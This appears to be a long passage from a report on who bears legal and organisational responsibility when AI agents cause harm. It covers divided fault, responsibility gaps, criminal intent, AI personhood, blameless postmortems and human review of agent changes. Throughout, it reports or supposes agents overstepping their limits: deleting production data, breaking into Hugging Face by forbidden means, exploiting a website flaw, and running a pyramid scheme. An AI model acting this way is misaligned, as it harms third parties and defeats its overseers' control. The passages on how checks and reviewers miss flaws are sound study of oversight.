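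The Act's clear line avoids arguments about who was in control at a given moment, but below that line the driver remains responsible for a car that does most of the driving. A Florida jury considered a crash involving such a car. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had a foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive.

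In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said that it would appeal, so the percentages and amounts may not be final. The jury found the driver mainly to blame but still held the maker partly responsible, which is what supporters of divided fault want courts to be able to do.

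Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose similar levels for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five by the user's role, from someone who directs every step to someone who can only watch and press a stop button. Pinsent Masons reads the UK taskforce's reasoning to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But vendors' standard terms generally leave the user responsible, whether the agent asks before each command or never asks.

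The comparison with cars has limits. No regulator certifies that an agent can run a company's database without supervision, and databases differ from one another much more than roads do. Handing control back to a person also takes time, and the PocketOS agent found the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

People also control more than an agent's autonomy. The developer and tool provider have the most influence over how independently an agent behaves, while the operator and the host decide what it can access. A rule that shifted all responsibility to the developer as autonomy increased would excuse an operator who gave a highly autonomous agent access to everything.

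### The cost of proving fault

Critics object that dividing fault, though sound in theory, works badly for the person who was harmed. That person may have to obtain records from four companies and pay experts to interpret them, and each company has a reason to blame the others. A rental company that lost one Saturday's business would probably drop its claim long before trial. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, says in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm".

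Dividing liability by fault can also leave the claimant without full compensation. Suppose a court values a loss at $300,000 and puts 40% of the fault on the host, 30% on the operator, 20% on the tool provider and 10% on the developer. If each pays only its own share and the host is bankrupt, the claimant receives $180,000. Many legal systems avoid this with joint and several liability, which lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them and leaves that company to recover the others' shares from them. The developer, though only 10% to blame, might then have to pay everything because it has the most money. The AI LEAD Act is unclear on this point because it makes developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of the harm that each one caused, and those two rules are normally alternatives.

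In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. Under Hand's formula, a company that has taken every worthwhile precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. In the hosting example, if the delay cost $600,000 a year, the host could leave out the delay and its customers would bear $500,000 of losses. The customers at least chose the host and could buy insurance or move elsewhere, but a stranger whose server an agent breaks into had no such choice. The case for strict liability therefore remains strong when strangers are harmed.

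Supporters of divided fault have a better answer to the problem of proof. The EU's presumptions show that lawmakers can shift much of the burden of proof to the company that holds the evidence while still asking who made the defective part. The AI LEAD Act has a milder version, under which a court may infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. Blaming another company is also a weaker defense than critics suggest, because a careful company has to allow for mistakes that others predictably make. For example, Railway could not easily defend an instant delete command by saying that customers should never lose a token.

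Lawmakers can also separate compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more work on combining different approaches to liability for agents, and British law already does this for cars. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This leaves disputes about the software to the companies that understand it. But the scheme depends on compulsory car insurance, and no such requirement applies to AI agents.

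## The view that some harms have no responsible party

A court can divide the fault for an accident only if somebody was at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that can learn would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Such a case is a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias had in mind the neural networks and other learning systems of the time, but the argument carries over easily to AI agents:

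1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns it has picked up from data. Its maker did not write them and cannot predict everything the machine will do.
3. The operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot step in fast enough to stop it.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
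5. The machine cannot be responsible, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
6. Nobody else is left, so no one is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up autonomous learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

The first premise is old and widely shared, since people generally excuse someone who could not have known or could not have acted otherwise. The second is true of today's models but ambiguous. A developer can't predict which command an agent will run on a given task, but it can predict that some agents will run destructive commands over millions of tasks, much as the owner of a large dog can foresee a bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. The argument works only if the developer can't foresee even the kind of harm, and that is much less often true.

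### An accident despite reasonable care

Suppose the online shop gives its agent a key that works only on a test database, keeps backups with a second company and insists on approving every deletion. The developer has tested the model on thousands of similar tasks and never seen it break into another system. The agent then needs a delivery company's price list. It finds a previously unknown flaw in that company's website, uses it to download the list and corrupts a day's delivery records in the process.

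The delivery company would probably lose a negligence claim, because neither the shop nor the developer skipped a reasonable precaution. Blaming their staff would be unfair. In this case Matthias's conclusion looks right, at least about blame.

But people have always suffered harm that was nobody's fault. If a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a parked car, the parked car's owner is unlucky, but few people would see a gap in morality. The agent's break-in feels different because the agent took a series of steps towards a goal, and a person who took the same steps would have done wrong. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves punishment.

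None of the three incidents described earlier is a clear case of harm with no responsible party. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file and Railway allowed instant deletion, Replit let its agent reach live data, and OpenAI did not run its monitors. At present, most well-documented harm by agents seems to involve decisions that someone can criticise. If companies become more careful, a larger share of the remaining accidents will resemble the delivery company's.

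### Replies from philosophers who doubt the gap

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and must answer for that choice. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage, even if the owner meant no harm. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Nelson hesitated to call AI models unlocked tigers but thought the comparison was a decent way to frame the problem. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about promises between independent parties. Burgess argues that whoever receives an output can refuse to act on it, so responsibility lies with those who accept it, and ultimately with the agent's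 owner.

The tiger comparison supports blaming a careless owner, but in the delivery company's case the shop had taken precautions. People take reasonable risks all the time, for example by driving to work, and a bad outcome does not make them blameworthy. The shop's choice to run the agent is a good reason for it to help repair the damage, but only a weak reason to think its owner is a bad person. Burgess's principle also doesn't fit the delivery company well, because the company never accepted anything from the agent.

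In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes blaming people, but also asking them for explanations and demanding changes. The delivery company can ask the developer why the model broke in and insist that the developer retrain it, and the developer can't refuse just because it was careful. This is close to Bovens's idea of accountability, which doesn't require anyone to have done wrong.

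In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs is more cautious, asking those who believe in gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. The second question is harder to answer than it looks. If the law compensated the delivery company and gave developers a reason to prevent the next break-in, the only thing missing would be a person to condemn. Some victims very much want one, but it is hard to argue that society should blame someone when no one is responsible.

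A company can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer do this for military robots, agreeing before a robot went into action to answer for whatever it did. Such a promise can create a duty to explain, apologise and pay, although critics are right that it cannot make someone guilty, any more than a friend can become a thief by volunteering to serve the thief's sentence. The promise should come from someone with the power to withdraw the agent. If a company made a junior engineer sign, the engineer would become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

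These replies reduce the gap Matthias describes to a small gap in blame. They also show that the law can make someone explain or pay even when nobody is to blame. Strict liability already works this way, and a legislature could use it now to compensate the delivery company. Criminal law is much harder to change in this way.

### A crime without a criminal

Crimes generally have two elements, which Just Security describes as a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the wrongful act is easy to identify, but there may be no culpable state of mind.

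The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew that they were doing so. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands for cases like this.

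Paul Ohm told senators that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment". According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Gabriel Weil similarly wrote that OpenAI would have been liable for an employee who broke into Hugging Face, but "when an AI agent does it, the law treats it very differently".

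*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026), a software developer's blog post, recounts Weil's example of the limits of employers' liability for their staff. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set by means it had forbidden. But the rule doesn't cover them, because they are not employees. Courts might extend agency law to cover AI agents, as some lawyers expect, but *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (Newman, 2026) cautions that the "agents" in that law have always been human.

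### Could recklessness be enough?

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the Act may reach further than this. It argues that a company could face charges under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage, if the company deliberately disabled an agent's safeguards and left the agent connected to outside networks. That conduct could fairly be called reckless, but the clause punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. As Voss notes, every version of the offence that might apply requires intentional access, so recklessness about the damage is not enough.

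The best-known early case under the Act depended on the same distinction. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he intended and disabled a good part of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, though not to disable them. OpenAI did not intend for other people's computers to be entered or disabled.

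Companies may find it harder to plead ignorance after repeated incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known its agents might do this. But the policy Johnson quotes appears to require knowing that particular agents are breaking into a particular company, not just that agents sometimes break out. Ryan Calo told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that a crime would occur and going ahead anyway. His description is stricter than the usual test for recklessness, which requires only knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would close part of the gap by making carelessness enough to hold developers responsible.

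### Amazon and Perplexity on appeal

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided who counts as accessing a website when an AI agent visits it. The court cancelled the March injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, having already put the injunction on hold during the appeal.

Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, wrote that the Act contemplates access by a person, and that the agent, "however advanced", is a tool. The court concluded that the customer was the person using that tool to access Amazon. Perplexity's agent runs in a browser on the customer's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a crime, and applied the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute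 in the defendant's favour.

According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a person does the accessing, and the difficulty is working out which one. Under the court's reasoning, the Australian who wanted a fitness class might be the person who accessed the gym's system, but he could still answer that he never intended a break-in. The ruling therefore moves the question of responsibility from the vendor to the user but leaves the lack of intent unresolved.

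The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. Amazon can still set conditions for its own customers in its terms of service.

### *The AI Criminal Mastermind*

Intent becomes even harder to find when an agent hires people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an April paper written mainly with UK law in mind, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers online to register a company and run its meetings. When the user comes back weeks later, the scheme is already operating.

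Krook considers each party that might be responsible for the pyramid scheme. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not intend a crime. The developer built the agent but did not foresee the scheme. The freelancers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent, and courts normally convict whoever set that person to work. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. In the pyramid scheme, the AI agent is in Saunders's position, but it has no legal personality and the law does not regard it as having a mind.

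AI agents can already advertise for people to do errands on a platform called RentAHuman, so the idea of an agent hiring a person is less far-fetched than it sounds. Krook quotes a posting that sought someone to hand a man a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club. Krook also says the platform is opaque and that some users call it a scam, so it is weak evidence that agents hire people on any scale.

The conclusion that no one is responsible goes too far if it covers more than criminal law. Anyone who lost money in the scheme could sue the user, who supplied a payment card and then ignored the system for weeks. Even within criminal law, a user who gives a vague instruction to make money and deliberately avoids finding out where it comes from may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge.

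Krook would fill the remaining gap with new offences. Users and freelancers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a crime. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm. The proposal seems harsh on freelancers, because a person paid to book a meeting room has almost no way to check what the meeting is for.

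A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that the law treat a company as if it had done whatever its AI agent did. Where guilt depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. Voss describes a related argument by the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who say that courts have always inferred and assigned intent to decide who is responsible for what. American law already convicts companies of crimes their employees commit, but in those cases at least one person did something wrong. Under the forum proposal, a court would have to infer a model's intent from generated text, which can leave out what drove the behaviour, and then convict a company in which nobody was at fault. Compensation achieves most of the same purpose without a criminal conviction.

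### "The AI did it" as a defence

Officials have been much firmer about civil claims. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban would cover Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

As Voss notes, the statute applies only to civil cases. It also leaves defendants free to dispute causation and foreseeability, or to show that someone else was at fault, and the claimant still has to establish a ground of liability. The shop in the example could not argue that its agent acted alone, but it could argue that it took every reasonable precaution, and it would probably win. AB 316 therefore stops companies from claiming a responsibility gap where none exists, but it does not make anyone liable for a harm that has no responsible party.

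The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position under Lina Khan, who chaired it until January 2025. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes her statement that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The article accepts this but adds that existing laws may be inadequate, especially where they depend on a state of mind. The commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices does not generally depend on intent. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the commission could use this power to investigate and fine developers whose agents break into other systems.

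### Making the agent itself answerable

If no person can be held accountable for an AI agent's actions, perhaps the agent itself could be. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not require deciding whether an AI is conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A company, for example, can own property and be sued but cannot vote. An AI agent might likewise be able to sign contracts and face penalties without having any of the other rights people have.

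Leibo and colleagues take the arrest of ships as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to pay, the court can sell the ship. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. A court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, also thinks that agents with no owner fall outside corporate liability, and calls for an AI credit system.

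Truly ownerless agents should be rare, because property normally passes to heirs or to the state when its owner dies. A more likely problem is an owner nobody can identify. Even then, some company is renting the agent its servers and taking its payments, and could switch it off. The comparison with ships is also imperfect. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas an agent may own nothing, and seizing one copy of its software does not stop the others.

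Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its servers only because OpenAI came forward. *The Agents are Escaping* warns that the next such agent may not come from a major developer. A register linking each agent to a company would help victims begin to identify the owner. But an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to disclose its registration number, and vendors may also have reasons not to identify their agents. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have told Amazon an agent was visiting, because Amazon would have used it to block the agent. Registration would probably work only if hosting companies refused to run unregistered agents.

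Compulsory insurance can provide money to compensate victims without treating the agent as a legal person. According to Voss, Weil wants the duty to insure to begin when a developer first uses a model internally, because the Hugging Face incident involved no product on sale. But ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured party owes, so if the shop and the developer owe the delivery company nothing, their insurers owe it nothing either. Insurance would cover such losses only alongside strict liability or under a scheme that pays victims regardless of fault.

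The main objection to legal personhood for AI systems is that it would shelter the companies behind them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament saw no need for it.

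The history of shipping supports this view. An 1851 American law lets a shipowner who was not personally to blame limit its liability to the ship's value after the accident, plus the freight charges due. When the Titanic sank, its owner used this law to argue that it owed less than $100,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats plus the money paid for the voyage.

An agent registered as a person could produce the same result. Suppose it holds $1 million in insurance and causes $5 million of damage. If it is the only defendant, the victim loses $4 million, and a company planning something risky has an incentive to use a poorly funded agent. If the company is also liable, the victim can recover the full $5 million from it, but then personhood adds little beyond a named defendant and a fund. Burgess imagines the law treating agents first as objects, then as minors and only much later as responsible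 individuals. Until an agent can own enough to pay for its mistakes, any rule that lets a victim sue it should preserve the claims against its developer and operator.

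## Engineering teams and the person who approved the change

Since an AI agent cannot yet answer for its own mistakes, blame often falls on the last person who approved its work. In a software company, that is usually an engineer. Some people think this engineer must answer for the change, because otherwise nobody will check agents' work properly. Others think the organisation must answer for it, because blaming one engineer hides the faults in the organisation's systems that made the mistake likely.

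An outsider seeking compensation may not care which view is right, since the employer generally pays either way. It matters a good deal inside the company, because it affects how honestly engineers describe an accident and therefore whether anyone fixes the cause.

### The case for naming an engineer

Engineers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, a page that shows colleagues which lines the change adds and removes. A colleague reviews it, and if they approve, someone merges it into the shared code. The approval is useful only if the reviewer has a reason to withhold it, and a reviewer who will never hear about a bad change again can approve everything. A person who writes code at least has a reputation to protect, but an AI agent has none.

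*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many open-source projects, whose code anyone can offer to change, have policies that generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that software teams can be too reluctant to say who was at fault. Accidents in aviation and medicine are rare and serious, whereas software incidents are frequent and mostly mild, so teams rely on them for everyday learning. An engineer who never hears that something was their fault may miss the lesson. This is a fair point about a broken web page, but it is less persuasive when an agent deletes a customer's records, because the stakes are closer to those in medicine and people have more reason to hide their mistakes.

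The main worry on the other side is that people will fear punishment. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post by the engineer John Allspaw, describes a cycle that begins when managers punish someone for an accident. Engineers trust their managers less and stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, hidden weaknesses stay in place, and the next accident becomes more likely.

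### What a blameless review involves

Site reliability engineers at Google, who keep its services running, try to avoid this cycle with blameless reviews. After an incident, they write a postmortem, a record of what happened, its causes, how staff responded and what the company will do to prevent a repeat. Teams agree beforehand on what will trigger a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the usual triggers, including noticeable downtime, a monitoring failure and any data loss.

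In a postmortem, engineers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Senior engineers check whether the analysis is deep enough and whether the planned fixes have the right priority. The team shares the postmortem widely within the company.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop approved a command that deleted the orders table. In a blameless review, her team would ask whether the approval window showed that the database was the live one, how many requests she had already answered that morning, and why the agent's key could delete orders at all. Reviewers looking for a culprit could stop at "she should have read it" and miss answers that would help protect the next engineer as well.

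At Etsy, an engineer who contributed to an accident still has to explain what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. They also help to design the remedy. Allspaw writes that engineers are "very much on the hook" for making the company safer. He also distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and relies on engineers to help decide where the line is, so the assumption of good faith need not protect someone who lied or sabotaged a system.

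A blameless review provides the explanation and questioning in Bovens's definition of accountability, but it removes most of the personal consequences for the engineers involved. Someone else therefore has to face them, most naturally the managers responsible for completing the fixes. If the fixes are never finished, the company has held nobody to account, however thoughtful its postmortem. Stay SaaSy notes that follow-up work often has medium priority and that teams sometimes forget it.

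The reviews are also internal, so a PocketOS customer could not have attended one at Railway. A company that expects a lawsuit also has reasons not to be frank in writing. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, so the case for them rests mostly on experience and on the plausible claim that people say less when they are frightened.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who could have done little to prevent an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame.

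Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The press blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

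Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced those on this plane, and many headlines still focused on the pilots. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls.

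The pattern reappeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

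Some accidents don't follow this pattern. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault. Investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone understands it. Accidents involving agents often become public quickly, as the PocketOS deletion did.

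Elish's concept describes a mismatch between blame and control, so it fits an engineer who approved an agent's change only if approving gave that engineer little control. The concept can apply even when the people blamed made mistakes, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they turned off the pumps.

### Whether approval is control

In *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026, revised September), Farrag and Saber compared what vendors' contracts expect of users with what the vendors' products require. The 121 documents they collected cover four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the controls that code-hosting platforms offer, and include 18 policy documents from seven providers.

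Researchers followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the code, opening the pull request, running automatic checks, reviewing the change, approving it, merging it and deploying it. For each event, they examined who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

A second person classified 13 of the safeguards without seeing the first author's answers. The two agreed on 12 of 13 when judging whether a safeguard forces a check before work can continue, and on 11 of 12 when judging whether a person does the checking. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. These scores are good, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the second runs from 0.28 to 1. Much of the other coding had no second reader.

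Treude found that vendors' terms generally make users responsible for the output. Several expressly require users to check it, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that records whether anyone did. An approval shows only that someone with the authority to approve did so. On GitHub, for example, the automatic workflows on an agent's pull request do not run by default until a person with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the workflows run whether or not they do.

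Cursor also offers a product that can approve pull requests itself. It rates each one by risk and can approve those below a limit that the customer sets once, unless an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. This is legally compatible with automatic approval, because a customer can remain responsible for work it delegates, but the customer may be responsible for a change that no human has read. On 1 September GitHub announced that its AI reviewer could also approve changes if an administrator allowed it. Both features are optional.

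Of the 18 safeguards that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 force a check. Vendors say customers can switch 13 of those 15 on or off or may be able to bypass them. One exception is GitHub's rule that its Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub also doesn't count one from the person who gave the agent the task, so someone else has to approve the change. An administrator usually chooses the optional settings for the whole team, and a reviewer may be unable to change them.

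The study examined documents rather than behaviour, and it did not show that the missing record has harmed anyone. Claims that something is undocumented are also easy to get wrong. Later readers refuted five of the eight that Farrag and Saber originally made, though rereading the documents confirmed the finding about the duty to check.

### What reviewers catch

Reviewers were an unreliable safeguard long before AI agents wrote code. Farrag and Saber cite a 2013 study in which Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft. They found that 14% concerned defects, while about twice as many suggested improvements to the code. In 2015 Czerwonka and colleagues put the share concerning defects at about 15%. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that engineers committed 70% of changes less than a day after sending them out for review.

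Review still seems to help when people take part in it. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and found more defects after release in components whose reviews had little participation. Review also serves purposes other than finding mistakes, such as keeping code readable.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had comments only from AI systems, 10% only from people and 31% from both.

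Agents' changes look less neglected when compared with people's. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. By the paper's counts, a person commented on about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. The rest included many short remarks such as "thanks", which the classifier did not separate from serious criticism.

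A missing comment does not prove that nobody read the code. Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Only 15% of the merged requests showed explicit reviewer involvement. A third of the rejected ones had no visible reason for the rejection, although somebody had evidently made that decision.

Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people. It also found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The lower rate may mean that AI reviewers' suggestions are worse, or that people find them easier to ignore.

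Lenient review would matter most if it let more defects through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this at one company by measuring how often engineers who had merged an AI-written change opened a bug fix in the same project within a week. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, from a base of 45.5%. But the same engineers also opened more pull requests for new features, by 4.8 points, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work overall rather than more mistakes to repair. The paper calls the result suggestive because the study could not determine whether a fix concerned the same code. A count of routine fixes would also reveal little about rare disasters.

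### Approving hundreds of commands

Reviewers of a pull request can usually take their time, whereas a permission request interrupts an engineer's other work. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on these requests, in support of a product that replaces most of them with an automatic check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have a larger decision to consider.

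Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

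The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so engineers guarding a real database might do better. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". An engineer approving the sixtieth command of the morning has formal control over it but often little practical control.

It might seem to follow that an automatic check should replace the engineer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why two checks can be weaker together than their separate scores suggest. Let b be the chance that an agent puts a flaw into a particular change, and t the chance that the reviewer misses that flaw. Across all changes:

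chance that a flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the changes that an agent tends to get wrong are also the ones where the reviewer tends to miss flaws. Suppose half of all changes are easy and half are hard. The agent introduces a flaw in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer misses 5% of flaws in easy changes and 35% in hard ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages suggests that flaws escape in 2% of changes. The true figure is higher:

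½ × (0.02 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.18 × 0.35) = 0.032, or 3.2%

Ghanem argues that models with similar training are especially likely to share blind spots, though this remains a hypothesis for systems in which AI writes, defends and tests the code. The 89% in Anthropic's experiment is for commands that researchers planted, and the check may do worse on Claude's own mistakes. Some evidence from real use favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But a model graded the sessions, and users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't.

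Ghanem notes that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is also no longer an independent check on it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production.

### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, stopped working in mainland China. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, Financial Times, 20 February 2026) reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers also had not obtained the approval from a second person that was normally required.

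Amazon confirmed the disruption but called it brief and attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production.

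The two accounts differ less than the dispute over them suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, and the newspaper's sources agreed that the engineers had left it unsupervised. The accounts disagree about a second outage, which employees also linked to an AI tool. Amazon denied that this outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

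In March, after a series of failures on its shopping site, Amazon again blamed user error. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This time the company acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. A senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, though Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI.

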